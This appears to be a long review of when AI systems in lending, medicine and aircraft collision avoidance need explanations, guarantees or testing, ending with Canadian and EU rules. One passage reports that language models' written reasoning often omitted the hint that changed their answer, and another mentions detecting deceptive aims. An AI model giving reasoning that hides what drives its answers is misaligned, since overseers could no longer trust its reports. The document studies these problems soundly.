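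One objection is that information about the whole system would be enough. A lender could publish what its model is designed to do, how often it errs and how appeals work, without explaining how the model works internally. Buijsman, who has proposed a scheme of this kind, replies that such information helps people challenge the use of the system but not a particular decision. An applicant may accept every fact in their file and still dispute how the lender weighed them.

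*AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) recounts a related reason from Robbins (2019). When a decision can seriously harm someone, people must be able to make sure that it does not rest on inappropriate considerations, such as an applicant's race. Krishnan (2020), another critic whom Buijsman discusses, thinks this is possible without explanations, because auditors can compare outcomes across groups. Such comparisons can reveal a pattern of discrimination, but not why a particular applicant was refused. A proof that changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the decision would cover every case, though the model might still use postcode as a substitute for race.

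Holm bases the need for explanation in medicine on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is accurate and describe the side effects, but can't say why this treatment should work better than the alternatives. The patient may also care about things the system didn't account for, such as continuing an activity that matters to them.

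Some medical decisions don't call for this kind of deliberation, so Holm's claim doesn't cover them, and validated accuracy may be enough. Doctors also may not share the philosophers' priorities. *The Black Box and the Physician*, a study of systems for treating cancer and multiple sclerosis, found that medical professionals cared far more about training data and validation than about a system's internal logic.

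These arguments support explaining a decision to the people it affects. They give no reason for an applicant or a patient to understand the whole model, and they hardly apply to collision avoidance, where nobody has time to contest an output.

### When accuracy matters more

High stakes can also be a reason to accept an opaque model. London (2019), as Buijsman reports, argues that medicine often lacks a theory of why a treatment works, and that doctors use the treatment anyway if tests show that it works. Where people don't understand the underlying causes, London thinks it wrong to put explainability ahead of accuracy, because doing so may leave patients undiagnosed or lead to unnecessary tests. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument, which holds that people should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

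Suppose an opaque model detects 95% of cases of a disease and a readable one detects 90%. For every thousand people with the disease, the readable model misses 50 more. That may be acceptable for a mild disease if doctors can follow the model's reasoning, but it is much worse for a fatal one. So when accuracy and interpretability conflict, higher stakes make the loss of accuracy worse, and interpretability must bring a correspondingly larger benefit to justify it.

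Rudin would deny that the conflict is common. Buijsman accepts London's concern with outcomes but raises a different objection. A hospital wants correct decisions, and an accurate model does not ensure them if doctors ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Explanations might reduce both kinds of mistake. They might also help people find out why an error occurred and prevent it from recurring.

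London's supporters can reply that the hospital should test the doctors and the model together. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite all these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. Experiments are then needed to find out whether explanations improve decisions.

### The double standard

People also make serious decisions that nobody can fully explain. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons for a decision but can't describe what their brain did to reach it. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that many proposed rules would hold AI to an unnecessarily high standard of transparency, above what people normally meet. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied, in Ross's summary, that there may be a double standard but the higher standard for AI is appropriate.

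There are good reasons to treat models and human decision-makers differently. One loan officer's odd habits affect that officer's applicants, whereas a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it assesses. Models also fail in ways that people don't expect. Buijsman mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on the motorway because their software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Few human drivers would make that mistake, so a driving test designed for humans would not cover it. But these differences mainly justify more testing and monitoring, and they justify more explanation only if it would expose faults that tests miss.

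Ross thinks experts are a better comparison than ordinary people. Someone in the path of a hurricane may reasonably leave home because a meteorologist says so, without being able to follow the reasoning behind the forecast. In Ross's view, people want transparency mainly because it helps establish that something is trustworthy, and there may be other ways to do that. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because other meteorologists can examine the forecaster's reasoning, while, as Ross acknowledges, there may be nobody who understands how a very complex model arrives at its output.

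Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that the sort of explanation people normally accept is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, even when the stakes are high, provided that it also tracks the system's behaviour. Such an explanation cites beliefs and desires, for example that a judge gave a lenient sentence because the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate them. A language model's written reasoning has this form but may not track the model's behaviour. In the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, models often did not mention the hint that had changed their answer.

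If the required explanation is this modest, a company can't excuse itself from giving one by saying that nobody can describe every calculation in its network, and a critic can't reject the network merely because the explanation is incomplete.

### Verification and appeal instead of understanding

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about a model's internal mechanism can make its use safer, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition for using the model. They argue that the evidence is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or takes responsibility for it.

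They begin by noting that AI systems perform unevenly across tasks. In a field experiment with consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. They therefore argue that permission to use a model should apply to a particular use and not to the model in general. They also compare AI with surgery. A hospital authorises a surgeon based on training, examinations and results, without needing a theory of how the surgeon thinks, and can withdraw permission if things go wrong.

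For a high-stakes use, they propose six requirements:

- Permission covers a defined use.
- Somebody independent can check the outputs.
- Somebody monitors the system after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible for it.
- People affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
- There are rules, set in advance, for withdrawing the system.

Each requirement scores 1 if the system meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital that met only five would still score 0. Taking the lowest score prevents a strong result on one property from hiding a failure on another, as it can in an average.

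Existing practice falls well short. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the American regulator, the FDA, in which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release. They rate criminal justice especially low. COMPAS, a prominent tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, did no better than a simple model with two features, according to Dressel and Farid (2018). That result also supports Rudin, because a court could have used a readable model without losing accuracy.

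The proposal still requires some interpretability. Because it calls for reasons and appeals, it needs explanations of individual predictions, at least a counterfactual or a notice of the main reasons for a refusal. Konrad and colleagues also grant that inspecting a model's mechanism is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. So their conclusion that mechanistic understanding is unnecessary holds only for uses where other checks work.

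Where no adequate check exists, they would forbid consequential use unless a responsible human makes the decision. This safeguard depends on the human being able to notice when the system is wrong.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A more accurate system can also lead people to make worse decisions. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Buijsman describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Those given a system with 85% accuracy made worse decisions than those given one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

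Telling people how accurate a model is has little effect on how often they agree with it. In a study by Yin and colleagues (2019), people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate.

The common types of explanation have not solved this. Buijsman cites four studies in which feature attributions or counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on AI or their overall performance. One likely reason, which Holm describes, is that a heatmap of a lung scan shows where the model found something important but not what it found, so doctors tend to assume that the model noticed whatever they would have noticed themselves. Seeing a model's workings can also distract people, as when those who saw the apartment formula were less likely to correct its obvious mistakes.

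Buijsman interprets these results differently. Participants in such studies were usually no better at predicting the model, so the explanations may not have given them any understanding. If so, we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding could do. This argument is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss any negative result unless some explanations do help.

Explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance in studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025). Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much when its answers got worse. So explanations seem to help when checking them takes less effort than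 solving the problem from scratch. A list of feature weights rarely meets that condition, because a person can accept every weight and still not know whether the answer is right.

Johnson tested whether people check more carefully when more depends on the answer. In the study, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from 40 images of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with AI advice, which was wrong for 12 of the images. For one group, the disease was mild and reasonable accuracy earned a bonus of £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and participants stood to lose a bonus of £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

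With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision, but they were no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the typical participant in this group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Johnson concludes that people under pressure deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The estimates support the weaker claim that deliberating longer stopped helping under pressure, with little sign that it did harm. Taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping a right answer in the low-stakes group, but made almost no difference in the high-stakes group.

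The experiment was small and used members of the public. It tested advice without explanations, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have helped. But it counts against the assumption that a human check becomes more reliable just because the decision is serious. An organisation that relies on such a check should test it with realistic errors and pressure.

### Finding an error inside a model and correcting it

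Researchers might avoid the weaknesses of human readers by using a model's internal activity to correct its errors directly. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45.1%). The team then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity to distinguish hazardous from harmless cases, and it scored 98.2%.

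The team describes the 53-percentage-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. That figure is hard to interpret because it compares two different measures, the share of hazards that the model reported and the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one.

The model's reports were also better than the 45.1% detection rate indicates, because the software that classified its answers looked for certain keywords and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With improved software, the rate rose to 72.9%, which would reduce the gap to about 25 points.

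The probe's score may also be inflated. One doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient records. A probe that only recognised which of the two collections a case came from would score about 83%.

Konrad and colleagues cite the 53 points as a gap between detecting hazards inside the model and correcting its output, but the figure doesn't measure corrections. Basu and colleagues tested corrections separately by altering the internal activity of Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts.

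| What the team altered | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts linked to the hazard (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, for comparison (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features linked to hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activity at one layer, towards that of detected hazards (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
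| The same, at the layer where the probe did best (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The team found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards changed no outcomes. The last method in the table did best, with a net gain of 15 cases, though it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the method also caused false alarms.

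This is better evidence than the 53-point figure that people can find information inside a model without being able to use it to control the model. But it comes from one task and two fairly small models, which the team did not try retraining. The internal information may still be useful. Basu and colleagues suggest using a separate probe to flag doubtful cases for a person, which would require detecting errors but not correcting them inside the model.

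### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Organisations can also arrange the work so that a person can explain the decision even though nobody can explain the model. Buijsman thinks this can meet all the requirements behind the arguments for explainability, and gives three examples.

One system suggests which tests to run when doctors suspect sepsis. The doctors then diagnose the patient from the results, which they know how to interpret. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a concern from either led to further examination. A health insurer lets a model approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it.

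High stakes would then call for better explanations of decisions but not necessarily of models. But this arrangement has weaknesses. A model that suggests tests influences what evidence the doctor sees and could steer the doctor away from the test that mattered. An employee who knows the model did not approve a claim may take that as a reason to reject it.

The insurer's arrangement would be riskier for a lender. Paying a claim by mistake does the claimant no harm, but approving a loan that someone can't repay may leave them in serious debt. So a lender that automated its approvals would need to be able to justify them as well as its refusals.

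## Setting the required level of each property

Lending and aircraft collision avoidance both involve high stakes, but the arguments for explaining decisions apply far better to lending. The two uses can differ in this way because the severity of an error, its reversibility, the number of people it affects and who bears the loss can vary independently. It also matters how long people have to react to an output and whether they can check it before they act. Each of these factors can increase the need for one property without changing the need for the others.

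### What each part of the stakes calls for

The severity of an error determines how much effort should go into preventing it, but not what kind of effort. People don't demand explanations from one another on the basis of severity alone. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues and experienced doctors do not, although the patients of both have just as much to lose. Experienced doctors make fewer mistakes, and their time is worth more. In American courts, a judge has to give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness.

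Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally owe an explanation when their decision affects somebody else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree. After a serious injury, for example, people may ask for an explanation with less reason to suspect an error.

A decision that someone can contest, such as a loan refusal, meets these conditions well. Applicants know things about their own cases that the lender doesn't, and the lender can reverse a refusal. Applicants also bear most of the loss from a mistaken refusal, so the lender has much less reason to look for these mistakes than for mistaken approvals, which lose it money when borrowers default.

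The need for explanation may not always rise with the stakes. Irreversible errors are worse than reversible ones, but an explanation that comes after an irreversible error is too late to help the person harmed. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a British programme on the safety of autonomous systems, makes a related distinction. In one project, accidents may need to be explained afterwards for legal reasons. In another, no accident is acceptable, and predicting what the model will do may matter more.

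Whole-model understanding is most useful when people use a model in conditions where nobody has tested it, which becomes more likely as more organisations adopt it. Suppose a bank starts using the lender's card in a country where few people have ever borrowed money. Nearly every applicant there has no missed payments, so that answer is weak evidence about them, but it still adds 2 points. Anyone who can read the card can spot this before the bank makes its first loan there. Explanations of earlier decisions would probably not reveal the problem, and the proof about missed payments would still be true.

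The history of collision avoidance complicates this argument. TCAS, the warning system that airliners must carry today, uses if-then rules written by experts, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Its design reflects the air traffic of the 1990s, and it issued more and more needless alerts as traffic grew. Engineers could read the rules but found it hard to predict how changing one would affect the system's behaviour. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a large table of numbers, which a computer calculates from a model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for collisions and needless alerts.

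The table is harder to read than the rules but easier to update, because engineers can adjust the penalties, recalculate the table and test it again. So retesting can replace whole-model understanding if people notice that conditions have changed and can reproduce the new ones, at least in simulation, but it is a poor replacement otherwise.

If nobody has time to check an output or can undo its effects, any assurance about it has to exist beforehand, which favours guarantees. But a guarantee requires a specification. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call guarantees the gold standard for problems that people can fully formalise, and think most problems cannot be fully formalised. When nobody can specify the right action, as in steering around a pedestrian, the alternatives are extensive testing, a slower system that leaves time for checks, or no automation.

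### A loan refusal, a hospital alarm and a collision warning

The table below compares three uses. The hospital alarm is an imaginary system that monitors patients' readings and alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| | Loan refusal | Hospital alarm | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious error | Refusing someone who would have repaid | Staying silent while a patient gets worse | Steering an aircraft towards another |
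| Can anyone reverse it? | Usually | Only if staff notice in time | No |
| Who bears most of the loss? | The applicant | The patient | Everyone on board |
| Time to react | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours | Seconds |
| Can anyone check the output first? | Yes, the applicant can check the facts behind it | Yes, but only if the alarm sounds | Hardly |

The refused applicant needs a per-prediction explanation, but not necessarily the fullest one. Singh, Cheong and colleagues (2021), in *LEx*, propose choosing an explanation by two factors: the stakes, and the sensitivity of the facts it mentions, meaning how strongly the person is likely to react to them. They start from the bare decision and add three layers:

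1. The features that mattered, such as income.
2. A counterfactual, such as an income that would have been enough.
3. What the person could do about it, such as getting a second job.

They class loan refusals as high-stakes but suggest stopping at the second layer unless the applicant asks for more. Earlier research had found that people considered advice to find a better-paid job condescending. For an employee who can't log in to a work account, a low-stakes case, they would go straight to the third layer and suggest resetting the counter of failed attempts or waiting 48 hours. The framework is a proposal with a few worked examples, and it concerns whether an explanation is appropriate, not whether it is true. But the examples are good evidence that a more important decision doesn't always need a longer explanation.

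Other people involved in the same loan need different things. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the European regulation research centre CERRE, sets out a grid of audiences and purposes. In one example, software flags possible terrorist content on social media. The employee who reviews a flagged post needs an explanation of that result to evaluate it, while the developers need both local and global explanations to control how the system performs. Similarly, a loan applicant may need only a counterfactual, while the staff who decide whether the model is still suitable after a recession need to understand it as a whole. A single required level for the lending model would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups.

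When the hospital alarm sounds, a short explanation helps. A nurse who sees that falling blood pressure and a rising heart rate triggered the alarm can check both at once. The explanation may also help staff dismiss false alarms, which do little harm individually but lead people to ignore the system. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the same problem in cockpits, where needless alerts can cause fatigue and distrust.

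But the most dangerous error is a missed case, which produces no alarm for a nurse to question. Staff can guard against missed cases only if they know which patients the model tends to miss, either from tests or from understanding how it works. Suppose the model relies heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a certain blood test. It could do well in the hospital where engineers trained it and badly in one where doctors order that test for everyone. Per-prediction explanations might reveal this after many false alarms, but someone who understood the model could anticipate it. Guarantees matter less here, because nobody can define sepsis exactly in terms of readings. A hospital can still require an alarm whenever a patient's oxygen falls below a fixed level, and a simple rule running beside the model can guarantee that.

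Collision avoidance leaves the least time for explanation, so pilots have to decide in advance whether to trust the system. These systems are most active in the last minute before a possible collision, and one such system, TCAS, assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. Pilots are supposed to follow its advice even if air traffic control tells them otherwise. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another.

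Much of that trust rests on testing, which has limits. Katz, Moss and colleagues note that if a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, engineers need to simulate billions of encounters to estimate it reliably by ordinary sampling. The team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests of the ACAS X version meant to replace TCAS. Formal methods can cover every case that satisfies their assumptions. *Reluplex* proved limits on individual advisories, but some researchers want guarantees about the whole encounter. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) aims to prove that a network keeps an aircraft safe for an unlimited time.

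Collision avoidance also has an unusually complete specification, because the ACAS X table already assigns an advisory to each situation on a grid of distances, angles and speeds. But even a heavily reduced version of the table exceeds 2 gigabytes, and a current flight computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues train a neural network to reproduce such a table, run it on every point of the grid, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none.

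Their best networks matched the original table on at least 97% of the grid, and the corrections raise this to 100% without anyone having to understand the network. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. But the team used simplified versions of the real systems, and the guarantee covers only the points on the grid. An earlier version of the method used verifiers to cover the continuous regions between points. Both versions guarantee only agreement with the table, so any mistake in the table remains.

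Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would leave some accidents possible. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues, TCAS "performed as intended". Investigators still need to reconstruct individual advisories, and both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast information about each one, which analysts use to find faults. So this use does require a kind of per-prediction explanation, for investigators rather than the pilot.

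### What an explanation is worth

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, propose a three-step method for deciding how much to explain:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply, and whether the system needs explanations to operate.
2. Find out which explanation methods are technically available.
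3. Choose the global and local explanations whose benefits most exceed their costs.

They argue that the benefits of explanation generally increase with the potential harm, so a self-driving car justifies more spending on explanation than a system that recommends television series.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. Explanations let reviewers catch 60 of those errors (30%) that they would otherwise have missed. Each explanation costs $10, so explaining every decision costs $100,000.

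| Loss from each error | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of explanations | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60 | $3,000 | $100,000 | −$97,000 |
| $50,000 | 60 | $3,000,000 | $100,000 | +$2,900,000 |
| $50,000 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |

Explanations are worth their cost if

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost per explanation.

With these figures, the explanations are worthwhile only if the loss per error exceeds about $1,667. In the last row, reviewers catch no errors, so the explanations wouldn't be worthwhile however large the loss per error. The common types of explanation often fail to help people catch errors, so it isn't safe to assume a catch rate of 30% without testing it.

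CERRE warns that explanations sometimes make people complacent, so the catch rate can be negative. If explanations led reviewers to accept ten errors they would otherwise have caught, the additional loss would be $500 in the low-stakes case and $500,000 in the high-stakes one.

The formula can also justify explaining only some decisions. Suppose a cheap check flags 1,000 suspicious decisions that include half of the errors. Explaining only those costs $10,000 and catches 30 errors, so it is worthwhile if catching an error saves at least about $333. This calculation expresses in money the condition about having reason to suspect an error.

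The sum leaves out several things, including any accuracy lost by choosing a model that is easier to explain. If the explainable model were wrong 3% of the time instead of 2%, it would make 300 errors. Reviewers would catch 90 and leave 210, which is more than the 200 errors the opaque model would make with no explanations. Raising the stakes would then make the explainable model a worse choice.

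Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs of explanation: lost accuracy, designing the explanations, storing records of decisions, revealing trade secrets, conflicts with other aims such as security, less freedom to decide differently in future, and slower innovation. Their example of lost accuracy is the detection of money laundering. They cite estimates that the authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers, and a report that lists explainability as one reason banks don't adopt better detection software.

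Who bears the losses also matters. Suppose an error costs society $50,000 but the lender bears only $50 of it. The lender would then consider only the first row of the table and refuse to pay for explanations that would save other people millions. Beaudouin and colleagues see this gap as the reason for regulation, since the suppliers and customers of AI systems often ignore harms to others.

Some benefits don't depend on reviewers. An explanation of one error may reveal a fault that would have caused thousands more, so it can be worth far more than the loss from that error. If people have a right to explanations, as Vredenburgh argues, that right also covers correct refusals. A cost-benefit calculation can help choose an economical way to respect the right, but a low total would not show that the right doesn't exist.

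### Whether one property can make up for another

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees as alternative ways to hold an AI system to account. People trust encryption because of proofs, without asking for an explanation of each message. They can come to trust a diagnostic tool because of statistics showing that it reduces deaths, though those statistics can't establish whether a particular decision was at fault. Explanation is most useful for problems nobody has fully specified.

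Whether these properties are real alternatives depends on the goal. A regulator who wants to be sure that an applicant's recorded race never changes a decision can either rely on a proof or read the lender's card and see that it doesn't mention race. Neither would help a refused applicant find a mistake in their file.

Weaker evidence can also add up. If two checks each independently catch half of a model's errors, together they catch three-quarters. It is therefore reasonable to add scores that measure progress towards the same goal, but adding scores for different goals is misleading.

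*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that regulators could let banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards if they perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme situations.

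These safeguards can replace explanation in protecting the bank from bad predictions. Better performance may also mean fewer mistaken refusals. But if an applicant is refused over a missed payment that never happened, the model's average accuracy doesn't help them correct the error. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that decisions that must be explained to customers typically call for a higher standard, so the waiver makes most sense for models that banks use internally.

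Konrad and colleagues use a lowest-score rule in their measure, Verification Coverage, which rules out this kind of trade. They allow a weighted sum for convenience, as long as it never replaces the separate scores. They also rated the rules and institutions surrounding several uses of AI. The table gives two of these ratings, which are illustrative rather than measured.

| | Credit | Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure |
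|---|---|---|
| Permission covers a defined use | High | Medium |
| Independent checks | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring after release | Low | High |
| Clear responsibility | High | Medium |
| Reasons and appeal | High | Low |
| Readiness to withdraw the system | Medium | Medium |

If high counts as 2 points, medium as 1 and low as 0, credit scores 8 and autonomous systems score 6. If monitoring counts double, both score 8. The lowest rating for both is "low" whatever the weights. The profile shows that credit needs better monitoring and that autonomous systems need a way for people such as pedestrians to contest what the systems do.

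The minimum rule has weaknesses too. A system that goes from meeting one requirement to meeting five gets no credit if it still fails another. Someone also has to decide when a requirement is met, and much of the disagreement may move to that decision. And the rule could block a system that fails one requirement even if the people or software it would replace do worse on all of them. A regulator should therefore compare a rejected system with what will be used instead.

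The rule should set a minimum only for what a particular use requires, and let people meet it by any method that achieves the same purpose. Rating every system by its lowest score across whole-model understanding, per-prediction explanation and formal guarantees would also be a mistake, because the verified collision-avoidance networks would score zero for being unreadable, although no pilot needs to read them. For the lender, the minimum could be a true and usable reason for every refusal, and a proof of each limit that the regulator has stated. Proving more limits would not excuse the lender from giving reasons, and applicants would not need to be able to predict the model's other decisions.

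## How laws and technical standards scale their requirements

Regulators already set minimum requirements for many uses of AI. Most sort uses into grades by the consequences of an error and add requirements at higher grades. But the grades measure different things, and much of what is added is testing, paperwork and human review.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has one of the most detailed scales. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not banks, and applies to software that makes or supports decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. If a department used the lender's card to award grants, the directive would apply, because the points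 would replace an official's judgement. It would not apply to a program that only checks an age limit fixed by law.

The Government of Canada last amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (*Progress on AI in government*). The table below follows the government's 2024 draft of that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Its current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has the same steps for expert review.

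| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Published explanation of the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation to each refused client | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A person | A person |
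| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The published explanation is the closest the directive comes to requiring whole-model understanding. It must describe the data, the criteria and operations the system applies to them, and the main factors behind a decision. Departments must publish it even at the lowest level, and higher levels do not require more detail.

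Explanations of individual predictions are required from Level II, for clients who are refused something or face regulatory action. The draft requires the principal factors behind the output, such as the scoring or the weights, and an account of how officials used it. This requirement stays the same at higher levels, so someone facing an irreversible decision gets the same kind of explanation as someone facing a short-lived one. For the irreversible decision, however, a person has to make the final decision, more senior people have to approve the system, and at Level IV at least two experts have to write separate reports on it.

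Staff training requirements also increase with the level. At the two lower levels, employees learn to use the system and explain it in broad terms. At the two higher levels, they must also learn its technical aspects, and the training must be repeated. So the directive requires more whole-model understanding as the stakes rise, but only from staff, and it includes no test of whether they have it.

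The table also does not require a formal guarantee or a check that explanations are faithful. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canada's parliament that departments had asked what standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2023), part of a review of the directive, similarly noted that there were no criteria for what made an explanation meaningful. Later amendments list what an explanation must contain, which helps, but a department could cover every item and still describe the model wrongly.

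### How a Canadian system gets its level

A department determines the level by filling in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health and income, how long those effects last, and whether they can be reversed. They are worth at most 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for questions about data. A system that scored all 52 impact points and no others would get 31%, which is only Level II. That combination is unlikely, since a system that can do so much harm will usually handle sensitive data too. But the level also depends on factors other than the stakes, including how explainable the algorithm's outputs are. A department that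 chooses an opaque model may therefore face stricter requirements for the same decision.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as audit trails and consultation. A department that gets at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 98 risk points, or 58%, is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 83.3 points, or 49%, which is Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, although a wrong decision would harm the client as much as before.

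The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, so not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower a system's level. Expert reviewers are supposed to start by checking the answers, but Level I systems get no expert review.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act mostly uses a single threshold, unlike Canada's graded scale. It bans a few practices and imposes detailed duties on *high-risk* systems. These are either stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts. Three of the Act's articles deal with interpretability.

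- Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them properly. The instructions have to cover its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.
- Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. They have to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it.
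- Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain what role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 requires less than whole-model understanding, because an organisation can learn to interpret a score without knowing how the model computes it. Article 86 concerns a single decision and covers only the stand-alone uses, except critical infrastructure such as power grids. None of the three articles requires a formal guarantee. A separate article requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, which providers can support with tests.

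Once a system is classed as high-risk, the EU AI Act's requirements increase little with further risk. Article 14 requires oversight to be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, but it specifies only one extra step. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) similarly calls for more formal and robust human oversight where the risk is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

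Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under the amendment, software meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not perform a safety function, which should keep some products out of the high-risk class.

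It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, starts to apply. The article is outside the chapter of requirements for high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, so a refused applicant may struggle to rely on it before the rules that define those systems apply.

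### A refused phone contract

European applicants already have another right to an explanation, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked how the credit agency had reached that assessment.

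On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

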